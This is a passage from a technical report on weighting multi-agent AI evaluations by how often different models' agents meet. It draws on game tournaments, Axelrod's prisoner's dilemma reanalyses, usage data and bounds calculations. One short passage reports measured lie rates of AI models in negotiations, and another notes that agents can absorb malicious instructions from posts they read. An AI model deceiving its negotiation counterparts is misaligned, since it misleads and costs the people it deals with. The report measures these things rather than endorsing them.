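| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 4.9 | 1.8 |

The seven models rank in the same order with both partners, so no weighting of the two can change the ranking. Some models with adjacent ranks score too close together to separate with confidence, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 with the Will-Hanabi bot. With only two partners, there are also few chances for the order to differ. But the gaps between the strongest and weakest models are large, and general ability seems to matter more here than how well a model suits a particular partner.

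The weights still greatly affect the scores themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 15.5 points when it plays only with the bots trained on human games, and less than half as many when it plays only with the Will-Hanabi bot. Someone forecasting a model's performance would therefore need to account for the weights, although someone choosing a model could ignore them.

Weighting can reverse the order when a different kind of player is compared. Chirra and colleagues also tested programs trained with off-belief learning, which discourages agents from inventing private signals. The best of these scored 19.7 with the bots trained on human games, 1.1 points more than Claude Opus 5, but 5.2 with the Will-Hanabi bot, 7.2 points less. It would have the higher average only if it met the human-trained bots at least six and a half times as often as the Will-Hanabi bot. As with Gemini's exact payments in the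 group game, the reversal involves a player whose fixed habits suit some partners much better than others.

A ranking can also look stable because of how researchers calculate it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 older models on business negotiations. It gave each model one skill number and assumed that a model's expected share of the gains depends on the difference between its skill and its opponent's, with adjustments for role and for who speaks first. Under this assumption, a more skilled model does better than a less skilled one against every opponent. The ranking therefore cannot show whether two models change order depending on the opponent. An evaluator would need the results for each pairing to find out.

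The ranking of models in PieArena changed with the type of negotiation. Without extra planning tools, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first when the two sides could trade several issues, such as salary and start date, but eleventh when they haggled over a single price. GPT-5 ranked fourth with several issues and first with a single price. If an evaluator averaged the two skill scores, weighting each by how often that type of negotiation occurs, Claude Opus 4.5 would score higher than GPT-5 only if more than 83 per cent of negotiations involved several issues. Even this is uncertain, because the difference between the two models in negotiations over several issues was within the margin of error.

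Deception, which is closer to a safety measure, varied just as much. An automated judge gave o4-mini-high a lie rate of 6.4 per cent in negotiations over several issues and 46.8 per cent in haggling over a price. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 23.3 and 50.4 per cent. Since o4-mini-high lied less in both settings, it ranks as less deceptive whenever the same weights are applied to both models, but its overall lie rate could be anywhere between 6.4 and 46.8 per cent depending on the weights.

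## What Axelrod's tournaments show about the choice of opponents

Researchers have argued for more than 40 years over the tables of pairwise scores from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980 and later described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Every program played every other, and the highest average score won. The same simple program won both tournaments, and many readers took its success as general advice on how to behave. Because the scores and much of the original code survive, later researchers could check how much the result depended on the opponents.

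### Two round robins

The programs played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two players meet for many rounds, each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

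Axelrod's first tournament had 14 entries, mostly from people who had published on game theory, plus RANDOM, a program that cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each of the 15 programs played five games of 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself. The second tournament had 62 entries plus RANDOM, which made 63 programs and 3,969 cells, and its games averaged 151 rounds. Both tournaments ranked programs by the uniform average, with self-pairings included. Every opponent had equal weight, so RANDOM's weight fell from 6.7 per cent in the first tournament to 1.6 per cent in the second.

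Tit for Tat, which won both tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The scores measure success rather than harm, so higher is better. Tit for Tat averaged 504.5 points per game in the first tournament, against 500.4 for the runner-up, and 434.7 against 433.9 in the second. Two players who always cooperated would have earned 600 points each per game in the first tournament and 453 in the second.

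### One opponent decided the first tournament

The first tournament's runner-up was a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi (T&C for short). The full score table shows where Tit for Tat gained its lead:

| Opponent | Tit for Tat | T&C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Graaskamp** | 597 | 310 | +287 |
| **Joss** | 225 | 213 | +12 |
| **Feld** | 280 | 271 | +9 |
| **Tullock** | 279 | 291 | −12 |
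| **Name withheld** | 359 | 455 | −96 |
| **RANDOM** | 441 | 573 | −132 |
| **Other nine programs** | 5,387 | 5,394 | −7 |
| **Total** | 7,568 | 7,507 | +61 |

Tit for Tat scored higher than T&C against only three of the 15 opponents, and nearly all of its advantage came from Graaskamp's program. Without that program, T&C would have won comfortably. T&C would also have won if Graaskamp's program had counted about a fifth less than the others, or if RANDOM had counted one and a half times as much as each of the others, which would have raised RANDOM's share of the weight only from 6.7 to 9.7 per cent.

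The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. Another program, Downing, decided most of the ranking below Tit for Tat and T&C. Against Downing, those two scored about 600 points, while the other six scored between 158 and 309. Axelrod called programs like Downing kingmakers, because they did badly themselves but largely determined which of the top programs came out ahead.

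He also found three programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat if anyone had entered them. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row and would have averaged 532 points. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th. One of its new opponents, Tester, defects in the first round to see whether its partner retaliates. If the partner doesn't, Tester soon starts defecting in every other round. Because Tester never defects twice in a row, Tit for Two Tats never retaliates and keeps losing points.

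### Axelrod's hypothetical tournaments

Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a set of hypothetical tournaments to argue that the second result was robust. He had found that a program's scores with just five of the 63 opponents predicted its overall average very closely, explaining 96 per cent of the variation:

predicted average = 120 + 0.202 × S6 + 0.198 × S30 + 0.110 × S35 + 0.072 × S46 + 0.086 × S27

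Here S6 is the program's score with the opponent that ranked sixth, and so on. Axelrod treated each of the five as the representative of a larger group of opponents. To see what would happen if one group were five times as large, he added its term another four times:

new score = old score + 4 × c × s

where c is the representative's coefficient and s is the program's score with it. A sixth hypothetical tournament enlarged the part of each score that the five representatives did not explain.

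Tit for Tat won five of the six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other, which enlarged the group of Revised State Transition, the opponent that ranked 30th. Revised State Transition tries to work out how its partner responds and then plays accordingly. The winner of that tournament was a program by Robert Leyland, which had come 49th in the real tournament, about 50 points behind Tit for Tat. Leyland's program cooperates at first and then tests how much it can get away with, and it scored 90 points more than Tit for Tat with Revised State Transition. Enlarging the group therefore gained it 4 × 0.198 × 90, or 71 points, on Tit for Tat. By the same formula, Leyland's program would take the lead only once the group was almost four times its real size.

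Tit for Tat's five wins in six tournaments are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the five representatives were nice, and every nice program scored exactly 453 points with each of them. Enlarging their groups therefore raised the scores of all nice programs equally, so Tit for Tat was certain to stay ahead of the runner-up, which was also nice and trailed by less than one point. Only a program that defected first could have overtaken it in those three tournaments. In the sixth tournament, which enlarged the unexplained part, Tit for Tat beat the runner-up by only about half a point.

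### Weights that follow success

Axelrod also simulated a series of future tournaments in which successful programs became more common. He called this the ecological approach. All programs start with equal shares, and after each generation a program's share changes according to its score:

V_i = Σ p_j × score_ij

new p_i = p_i × V_i / Σ p_k × V_k

Here p_i is program i's share of the population, and V_i is its average score when it meets other programs in proportion to their shares, as under random mixing. In the first generation, V_i is the uniform average. After that, opponents that do badly count for less and less.

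By the 50th generation, the programs that had ranked in the bottom third had almost disappeared. Paul Harrington's program, the only one among the top 15 that was not nice, increased its share for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. It then ran out of programs to exploit and was extinct by the 1,000th generation. Tit for Tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

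This is a tougher test than enlarging one group at a time, because a program has to do well with other successful programs to survive. But the simulation only changes the shares of programs that people had already entered. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used a computer to evolve new programs against a fixed mix of eight representatives from the second tournament. In 11 of 40 runs, the typical evolved program did substantially better than Tit for Tat. These programs defected in the first round, used the reply to identify the one representative they could exploit, and settled into mutual cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod expected them to do worse with a different mix. If more successful programs had gained larger shares of the mix, the evolved programs would also have driven out the opponent they depended on.

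### A different format and a different way of winning

Rankings can also change when opponents drop out along the way. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, recalculated the first tournament as a contest in two stages. They assigned the 15 programs to three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, and the top scorer in each group went through to a final. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1 per cent of cases, but won only 11.0 per cent of the tournaments. T&C won 30.0 per cent. A program by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport, the first author of the reanalysis, won 24.8 per cent. (Anatol Rapoport, who submitted Tit for Tat, was a different person.)

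The finalists were usually nice programs, so the final tended to remove the kingmakers that had helped Tit for Tat. But the margins were tiny. In a final between the three programs just mentioned, Tit for Tat would score 1,790 points and the others 1,792 each, because they play the last few of the 200 rounds differently. When Rapoport and colleagues matched only the eight nice programs against one another, Tit for Tat tied for the lowest rank, but all eight published totals were within five points of one another, out of about 4,790. The reanalysis is good evidence that Tit for Tat had no advantage among nice programs, but weak evidence that it was any worse.

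The choice of criterion made a larger difference. If the winner had been the program that outscored the most partners, Tit for Tat would have come last, because it can never score more than its partner in a game. Rapoport and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.10) between the ranking by points and the ranking by number of wins. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45. Rapoport and colleagues also suspect that Tit for Tat would lose if the payoffs made a single defection far more harmful to its victim, but they did not rerun the tournament to test this.

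### Reruns with the original code

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the second tournament to work on modern computers and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat had the highest average score and won 63 per cent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31 per cent. It mostly plays like Tit for Tat but can escape long exchanges of retaliation. The opponents and their weights were the same in every run, so the winner changed only because some programs make random choices. The original runner-up fell to 12th place, possibly because the surviving code differs from the version Axelrod used.

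The researchers then asked what would have happened if more people had entered. They took 209 other strategies from a public software library, played all of them against one another and the original 63, and used the results to work out every possible tournament with one to four newcomers. This gave more than 78 million tournaments:

| Newcomers | Tournaments | Won by Tit for Tat | Won by Borufsen's program | Won by a newcomer |
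|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 209 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| **2** | 21,736 | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| **3** | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% | 0.3% |
| **4** | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% | 1.8% |

Tit for Tat was hard to displace from first place, although its share of wins did not rise or fall steadily. But even four newcomers account for only 6 per cent of the weight, so each program's score still depends almost entirely on the original field.

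When all 272 strategies played together, the original 63 made up only 23 per cent of the field. Borufsen's program was now the best of those 63, in 16th place, and Tit for Tat came 57th. Of the 15 strategies ahead of Borufsen's, 11 came from automated training rather than human design. They cooperated with one another but exploited weaker strategies, which Tit for Tat cannot do.

The original field suited Tit for Tat partly because Tit for Tat had won the first tournament. Entrants to the second had read a report on the first, and many wrote programs that resembled Tit for Tat or cooperated well with it. On average, programs in the second tournament cooperated 75 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent in the larger field. In a blog post about the research, *A new preprint* (2025), Knight concludes: "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake." The larger field is not a more natural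 population, since it contains whatever strategies researchers happened to write or train, and its ranking also depends on that selection.

In the second tournament, modest changes in the mix of opponents usually left the winner in place, but a different program won when most of the population was different. Stability under modest changes is not a general rule, because a small change in the weight of RANDOM or Graaskamp's program would have changed the winner of the first tournament.

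Playing conditions also mattered. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1 per cent chance of being switched to its opposite, Tit for Tat fell to 28th out of 63. This changed the scores in the cells, while the opponents and their weights stayed the same. Axelrod had earlier given programs in the first tournament a 1 per cent chance of misreading their partner's last move, and Tit for Tat still won.

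Programs with fixed code are much easier to study in this way than deployed AI models. Their rules stay the same, so researchers could combine one set of results into millions of hypothetical tournaments and rerun the programs decades later. A deployed model may behave differently after an update or with new instructions and tools, so the failure rates in its pairing table may be out of date by the time someone applies new weights. Axelrod's entrants also wrote their programs to score well in a round robin with two possible moves and known payoffs. Nobody chose those programs to represent agents that meet in practice, so we can't use the number of times Tit for Tat kept its place to estimate how often a ranking of deployed models would stay the same under new weights.

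## What is known about which agents meet

The rules of Axelrod's tournaments fixed how often each pair of programs met. No public source appears to give comparable figures for AI agents in everyday use. There is plenty of data on how much people use each model, but very little on whom each agent deals with.

### Five measures of the same usage

A model's usage share depends on what the evaluator counts. Suppose there are only two models, K and L. K is a cheap model used in shopping assistants that haggle with sellers' agents. L is an expensive model that programmers use for long coding jobs, mostly with no other agent involved. The figures below are invented and cover one day. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token.

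| Measure | Model K | Model L | K's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| **Requests** | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| **Tokens** | 4 million | 36 million | 10% |
| **Spending** | $4 | $360 | 1% |
| **Places in encounters** | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The programmers each send more and longer requests, and they pay ten times as much per token. But their agents seldom deal with other agents, so nearly all participants in encounters are K agents. If participants were paired at random, 90 per cent of encounters would be between two K agents. An evaluator who used K's share of tokens instead of its share of participants would estimate 1 per cent.

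The measures also differ widely in real data. The company OpenRouter gives developers access to several hundred models through a single connection. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records to study stock prices, but an appendix compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The second column below gives the open-weight share in the week of 13 April 2026. The other columns show what random mixing would imply if each measure were the right one.

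| Measure | Open-weight share | Both agents open-weight | One of each | Both closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | 45.2% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| **Tokens** | 48.4% | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| **Spending** | 15.3% | 2% | 26% | 72% |

Open-weight models are cheap, so they account for almost half of tokens but less than a sixth of spending. Estimating from tokens rather than spending therefore gives a frequency ten times as high for encounters between two open-weight agents. The true share of places in encounters could also fall outside the range of the three measures, as it does for Model K.

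### What OpenRouter's data covers

The best-known account of OpenRouter's traffic is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). It is based on 100 trillion tokens, and most of its results cover the year to November 2025. The team came from OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They could see which model handled each request, when, and how many tokens it used, but not the text. Over the year, closed models from outside China averaged 70 per cent of weekly tokens, Chinese open-weight models 13.0 per cent and other open-weight models 13.7 per cent.

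The study includes a table of total tokens by developer, which appears in a discussion of open-weight models and seems to count only those. It lists DeepSeek first at 14.4 trillion, OpenAI at 1.7 trillion and Google at 0.8 trillion, with no entry for Anthropic. Readers could easily mistake these figures for overall usage. Using them to weight agent pairings would make DeepSeek the most common partner by far and leave out every closed model.

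Aubakirova and colleagues consider OpenRouter representative because of its size and worldwide customers. Borri and colleagues think it probably over-represents developers and sophisticated users, and their case is stronger. They estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's tokens. In May 2026 it was processing about 100 trillion tokens a month, while Google alone reported 3.2 quadrillion, 32 times as many. OpenRouter's records also don't cover use through the ChatGPT or Gemini apps, or by companies that buy directly from an AI developer.

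The data also contains little information about agents in particular. Borri and colleagues count a request as agentic if the model calls an external tool. By April 2026 such requests accounted for about half of all tokens, up from almost none in early 2024. But a model can call a tool without meeting another agent, for example when it looks up a date in a calendar, and the records don't identify which requests were part of an exchange between two agents.

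### How often agents would meet their own copies

One statistic in the same appendix has a direct use for pairing tables. Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares in per cent. Under random mixing, the weight of a self-pairing is also the square of a share, so dividing the index by 10,000 gives the proportion of encounters that would be between two copies of one model. The same calculation with developers' shares gives the proportion between models from one developer. For the latest figures in the study, the results are:

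| Shares measured by | Same model | Same developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | 2.7% | 15.7% |
| **Tokens** | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| **Spending** | 9.6% | 34.4% |

The same-model figures are low partly because the index counts each version of a model as a separate model. Even so, they are far below the weight that a typical test gives to pairings of a model with itself. In a full table of five models, a uniform average gives these pairings 20 per cent of the weight, and the table would need about 37 models to bring that down to 2.7 per cent.

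Other evidence in the appendix suggests that self-pairings are much more common than random mixing implies, at least inside applications. In April 2026, 35.8 per cent of the applications that used OpenRouter called two or more models, and the rest called only one. If a single-model application runs a team of agents, they all run on the same model, so every pairing within the team is a self-pairing.

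If half of all encounters were inside one-model applications and the rest followed token shares at random, self-pairings would make up about 52 per cent of encounters instead of 3 per cent. The fraction of encounters inside such applications would matter far more than any model's exact share, but OpenRouter's data doesn't show that fraction. Many applications may run only one agent at a time. The 35.8 per cent figure also gives a student's experiment the same weight as a large business, and an application that appears to use one model may call others outside OpenRouter.

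The results also depend on the unit counted. Of the API keys (the codes that software uses to log in), 51.8 per cent were used to call at least two models. Among accounts, 70 per cent used models from at least two developers, and the average account used more than five models. One account can own several applications, each built on a different model, and can change models over time. These figures don't measure meetings between companies. A firm whose agents all run on one model may still deal with suppliers that use many others.

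### Downloads, installs and citations

Where request data is missing, researchers use proxies, which are quantities that should rise and fall with real use. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, a study of security threats, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) put four proxies for each model on a common scale and averaged them to get a deployment weight. The proxies were installs of related software packages, downloads of the model, downloads of ready-made software containers, and citations per year.

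Leaving out one proxy at a time to check the weights never moved any of the top five models by more than one place, or any model by more than three. This is evidence that no single proxy determined the order, but the check can't detect an error that all four proxies share. Closed models could cause such an error because nobody can download them, and an installed package for connecting to a company's service doesn't show which of its models the customer uses.

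A weighted average also requires the sizes of the shares, not just a stable order. Models A, B and C from the small table had shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, which gave a risk score of 5.6 per cent under random mixing. With shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the order would be the same but the score would be 8.0 per cent.

Download counts are a doubtful measure of use, even for open-weight models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compares downloads of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, with likes, which require a person to log in and click. The rank correlation is only 0.36. Scripts can download the same model repeatedly, so an automatic test that downloads a model every night could add more to the count than a business that downloads it once and runs it for a year.

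Counts of the requests sent to companies that host open-weight models would be a better guide. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) has such data, but the published figures cover only a selection of frequently used models. They show that demand is sharply unequal and that older versions are still in use. An evaluator who tests only the latest version of each model would miss pairings that still occur.

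Other proxies put different companies in the lead. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counts the models named in research papers. Of the 20,575 papers that use closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 95 per cent use OpenAI's, 23 per cent Google's and 16 per cent Anthropic's, with overlap because many papers use several models. The most commonly named models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are old. Among agent tools that an AI system helped to write, by contrast, 66 per cent show signs of Anthropic's Claude Code. Both results can be correct because they describe the choices of different groups, researchers and programmers, but neither measures a company's share of encounters between agents.

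### Counting the tools that agents use

The figure for Claude Code comes from a project by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Bank of England. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents connect to outside services such as calendars, web browsers or cryptocurrency wallets. The institute started the project because there was little public data on where and how people deploy agents.

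The results show where encounters could become more common. Tools that let an agent act, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 24 to 65 per cent of monthly downloads. Tools for open settings such as the web rose from 41 to 50 per cent. The number of tools that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of these are for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

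However, the tools work with any compatible agent, so the download data doesn't show which model will use a tool or what it will interact with. An agent using a payment tool might buy from another company's agent or from an ordinary online shop. The data suggests which kinds of task to test, since software and IT make up 90 per cent of downloads, but it isn't enough to determine any weight w_ij.

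### Moltbook, where the meetings are public

Researchers can observe which agents meet on one large platform, Moltbook. It opened in January 2026 and is a discussion site like Reddit on which only AI agents are supposed to post. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) combined three public copies of Moltbook's data, covering 3.5 million comments from 22,651 agents over three weeks. The records show which agent commented under which post, but they don't identify the models behind the agents, and the researchers had no access to those models.

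The reason is technical as well as commercial. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) explain in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* that each agent runs on one or more models and that Moltbook cannot read its settings, which are in files on its owner's machine. Even a full list of owners and their chosen models would not always show which model wrote a comment, because an agent with several models may switch between comments.

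Encounters on Moltbook are also hard to define. Only 5 per cent of the comments reply to another comment, and the rest respond directly to a post. An evaluator would count 3.5 million encounters in the same three weeks if every comment qualified, but about 177,000 if only replies to other comments did. Many of the comments involve little real exchange. When Shekkizhar and Earle had a language model classify a sample of 2,000, it labelled 28 per cent as spam and 22 per cent as off-topic. The sample deliberately included extra comments of certain kinds, so these figures are not estimates for the whole site.

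For some risks, even the larger count is too low. An agent can pick up a false claim or a malicious instruction by reading a post, and Li and colleagues note that logging what agents read is not currently feasible. The graph of who replied to whom therefore leaves out an unknown number of contacts through which harm could spread.

The number of agents is no better as a measure of activity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that Moltbook had over two million registered agents, roughly 90 times as many as commented in the three-week data. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports that the most active 1 per cent produced 47.7 per cent of the content. If most of these agents ran on one model, that model would be involved in a large share of Moltbook's encounters despite running very few of its accounts.

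### Identifying models from their writing

No published study appears to identify the models behind Moltbook's agents. It may be possible to infer them from writing style. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* describes a program that could tell which of 50 agents had written a text 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.8 per cent for human authors on Reddit. But the program identifies agents rather than their models, and much of an agent's style may come from its instructions.

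*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) comes closer, with a controlled experiment that tests whether a program can recognise which model wrote a piece of political analysis. After training, the program scored 0.945 out of 1 on Gemini, the hardest model to recognise, on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. Claude scored 0.70 without special training, compared with 0.20 for guessing. But the researchers knew which model wrote each text and had a fixed list of candidates. Outsiders studying Moltbook don't have that information to train on, and owners can give their agents any persona or model.

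Small errors would also distort the estimated shares of rare models. Suppose five models are in use, and a program names the right one 95 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four. A model that wrote 1 per cent of the texts would appear to have written 2.2 per cent, because more than half of the texts credited to it would come from other models. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the error rates, but to measure them they would need a sample of Moltbook agents whose owners had disclosed the models.

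### Who holds the missing data

The information needed to calculate encounter rates exists, but it is held in separate places. The table shows what different organisations can normally see when agents from two companies meet.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Requests to its own models, including text from the other agent | Which model wrote that text |
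| **Platform or marketplace** | Which accounts dealt with each other | The models behind the accounts |
| **Payment company** | Who paid whom, and how much | The models, and talks that ended without a payment |
| **Company that runs one of the agents** | Its own agent's model and every message | The other agent's model |

The designers of open protocols don't supply the missing data on which agents meet. They publish the rules for exchanging messages, but the messages travel directly between the parties, so there may be no central log. Measuring how often two models meet therefore requires either that agents declare their models to each other or that at least two organisations combine their records.

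Companies have reasons not to test their agents together or share records of real use. Hammond and colleagues note that commercial sensitivities can make it hard to coordinate even tests of how proprietary agents interact. Records of real use are more sensitive, since they can reveal who a company's customers are, how fast it is growing and which rivals it is losing business to. Borri and colleagues received OpenRouter's data under a licence that lets them publish only summaries. Moltbook, one of the few public records of agents meeting, may also become less open. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Meta had acquired it, so access now depends on the policy of a company that also develops models.

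Privacy is a further obstacle, because a negotiation between two agents can contain their clients' prices, addresses or medical details. One way to limit the exposure is OpenRouter's method of classifying requests by topic. The company offers a discount to customers who agree to the analysis, runs a classifier on about 0.25 per cent of prompts and keeps only total counts.

A platform could publish encounter rates as shares without revealing its total traffic. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* does something similar for requests by dividing every model's volume by the same undisclosed constant, which hides the volumes but preserves the ratios between models. A platform that asked each agent to state its model could count the pairings and publish the percentages without releasing any messages. However, it would have to trust the agents' statements, and competitors could still see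 which models were becoming more common.

### How quickly the shares change

Even accurate shares would soon be out of date. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2 per cent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens. Within a year, they reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Under random mixing, an increase in share from 1.2 to 30 per cent would raise the proportion of encounters involving at least one Chinese open-weight model from about 2 to 51 per cent. Encounters between two such models would become about 600 times as common.

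Claims about where the shares will settle have also become outdated quickly. In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues wrote that open-weight and closed models had reached an equilibrium, with open-weight models at roughly 30 per cent of tokens. By mid-April 2026, the open-weight share was 48.4 per cent in data from Borri and colleagues.

How long a set of weights remains usable depends on what it counts. Borri and colleagues calculated how many of the ten leading models and developers were still in the top ten some weeks later, on average, over the last 90 days of their data:

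| Top ten by | Models left after 4 weeks | Models left after 12 weeks | Developers left after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | 87% | 80% | 90% |
| **Tokens** | 58% | 35% | 85% |
| **Spending** | 70% | 35% | 80% |

If an evaluator takes three months to run and publish a test, about two-thirds of the top ten models by token use will have dropped out of the top ten by publication. Each developer's share of tokens changes much more slowly, because customers often move to a newer model from the same company. An evaluator could therefore estimate weights by developer and update them less often, but would still need to retest failure rates whenever a model changed.

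A risk score should at least come with the dates of both its test results and its weights, because a change in shares alone can nearly double the score, as happened when models A and C swapped shares.

### Whether publishing a score changes usage

Publishing a score could change the shares it was based on. For example, an evaluator might report the score of 5.6 per cent for A, B and C and name C as the riskiest model. If half of C's users then switched to A, the shares would become 65, 30 and 5 per cent, and the true risk would fall to 4.6 per cent, making the published score too high.

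It is uncertain whether users of agents respond to risk scores in this way. They do respond to new models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight usage jumped when major models came out and largely stayed up afterwards. Customers notice safety between agents less easily than price or ability, and most participants in Project Deal could not tell that a weaker model had cost them money. A large company that has to justify its purchases might take a published score more seriously than an individual would.

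Automatic routing could slow the response. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) examines services that choose a model for the user. OpenRouter's version sorts each request by task type and sends it to the model that the platform's users called most often for that type of task in the past seven days. Predicted quality and safety do not affect the choice.

In a hypothetical example, users choose the model for 80 of every 100 requests, sending 45 to Model M and 35 to Model N. The router sends the other 20 to M because it is more popular. A bad risk score then leads some users to switch from M to N, so that users send 37 requests to M and 43 to N. If the router's requests count towards popularity, M still leads by 57 to 43 and keeps receiving all the automatic traffic, even though users themselves now choose N more often.

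## What to test and report when encounter rates are unknown

Even without records of which agents meet, an evaluator who knows the usage shares can calculate the lowest and highest risk scores those shares allow. The evaluator can also report which missing fact would change the conclusion, and can divide the test runs so the results stay useful if better data appears.

### The range that usage shares allow

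Suppose Model P fills 80 per cent of the places in encounters and Model Q fills 20 per cent. Encounters fail 2 per cent of the time between two P agents, 30 per cent between P and Q, and 10 per cent between two Q agents. Let m be the share of encounters that are mixed. Each mixed encounter takes one place from each model, which leaves 0.8 − m/2 of encounters for P with P and 0.2 − m/2 for Q with Q. The risk score in per cent is then:

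2 × (0.8 − m/2) + 30 × m + 10 × (0.2 − m/2) = 3.6 + 24 × m

The most mixing occurs when every Q agent meets a P agent, which makes m 40 per cent.

| How agents meet | P with P | P with Q | Q with Q | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only their own copies** | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.6% |
| **At random** | 64% | 32% | 4% | 11.3% |
| **As mixed as possible** | 60% | 40% | 0% | 13.2% |
| **Equal weight for each pairing** | 33% | 33% | 33% | 14.0% |

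The equally weighted average of the three pairings is outside the possible range. It would be correct only if P and Q each filled half the places, and the evaluator knows they don't.

Even partial knowledge of how often different agents meet narrows the range of 3.6 to 13.2 per cent. If agents on the same model meet at least as often as chance predicts, the upper end falls to 11.3 per cent. If at least 80 per cent of encounters are between agents on the same model, it falls to 8.4 per cent.

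When the two agents have different roles, the limits depend on each model's share of its role. If the buying model makes a share b of all purchases and the selling model makes a share v of all sales, the fraction of deals between them must be at least b + v − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of b and v. These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) notes that some ways of matching the two sides reach each limit exactly, so shares alone cannot give a tighter range.

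The width of the range varies a good deal with each model's share of the buying and selling. In mismatched deals in Anthropic's Project Deal, a Haiku buyer lost $2.45 and a Haiku seller lost $2.68. With those losses, if Opus does half of the buying and half of the selling, the average loss per deal could be anywhere from zero to $2.57. If Opus does 90 per cent of the selling and 10 per cent of the buying, the average loss must be between $1.96 and $2.47. The second range is narrower because most deals in that market have to be mismatched, so the evaluator needs little information about who deals with whom.

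### Larger tables

With three or more models, a single number no longer describes the mixing, but a computer can find the range by linear programming. This is a standard method for making a weighted sum as small or as large as possible when the unknowns must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the encounter rates:

- minimise, and then maximise, Σ w_ij × r_ij
- no weight may be negative
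- for each model i, the weight of its self-pairing plus half the weight of its mixed pairings must equal its usage share s_i

*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) explains that the optimum of a linear program is the sharp bound, the tightest limit that follows from the stated facts. Forty models have 820 pairings if order doesn't matter, and standard software can easily solve a linear program of that size.

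For models A, B and C, with usage shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the range is 3.4 to 7.0 per cent. The uniform average of 9.0 per cent is again too high to be possible. The lower limit is slightly below the 3.9 per cent for agents that meet only their own copies, because B and C fail 7 per cent of the time when paired, less than the 9.5 per cent average for their self-pairings. Separating the models completely is therefore not always safest.

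If A and C swap shares, the range becomes 8.9 to 12.3 per cent. The two ranges don't overlap, so an evaluator can say that the swap would raise the risk however the agents mix.

These figures assume that each model opens half of its mixed conversations. An evaluator who doesn't know how often each model opens can give the two orders separate weights, which widens the first range to between 3.2 and 8.0 per cent. The evaluator can also enter uncertain usage shares in the program as limits. If P's share could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent, the range for P and Q widens to between 2.8 and 18.8 per cent, which now includes the equal-weight average of 14 per cent.

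### Which fact would change the conclusion

Overlapping ranges don't mean that a comparison has no answer. Suppose P's developer releases an update that cuts the failure rate with Q from 30 to 20 per cent but raises the rate between two P agents from 2 to 3. The risk score was between 3.6 and 13.2 per cent before the update and is between 4.4 and 9.8 after it. But the same encounters determine both scores, so an evaluator should calculate the difference directly:

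risk after − risk before = 0.8 − 10.5 × m

The update makes encounters safer overall if more than 7.6 per cent of them are mixed. A marketplace or a large customer may be able to tell whether the share is above this break-even weight without counting every pairing. Under random mixing, 32 per cent of encounters would be mixed, so the update would be harmful only if P and Q agents were almost completely separate.

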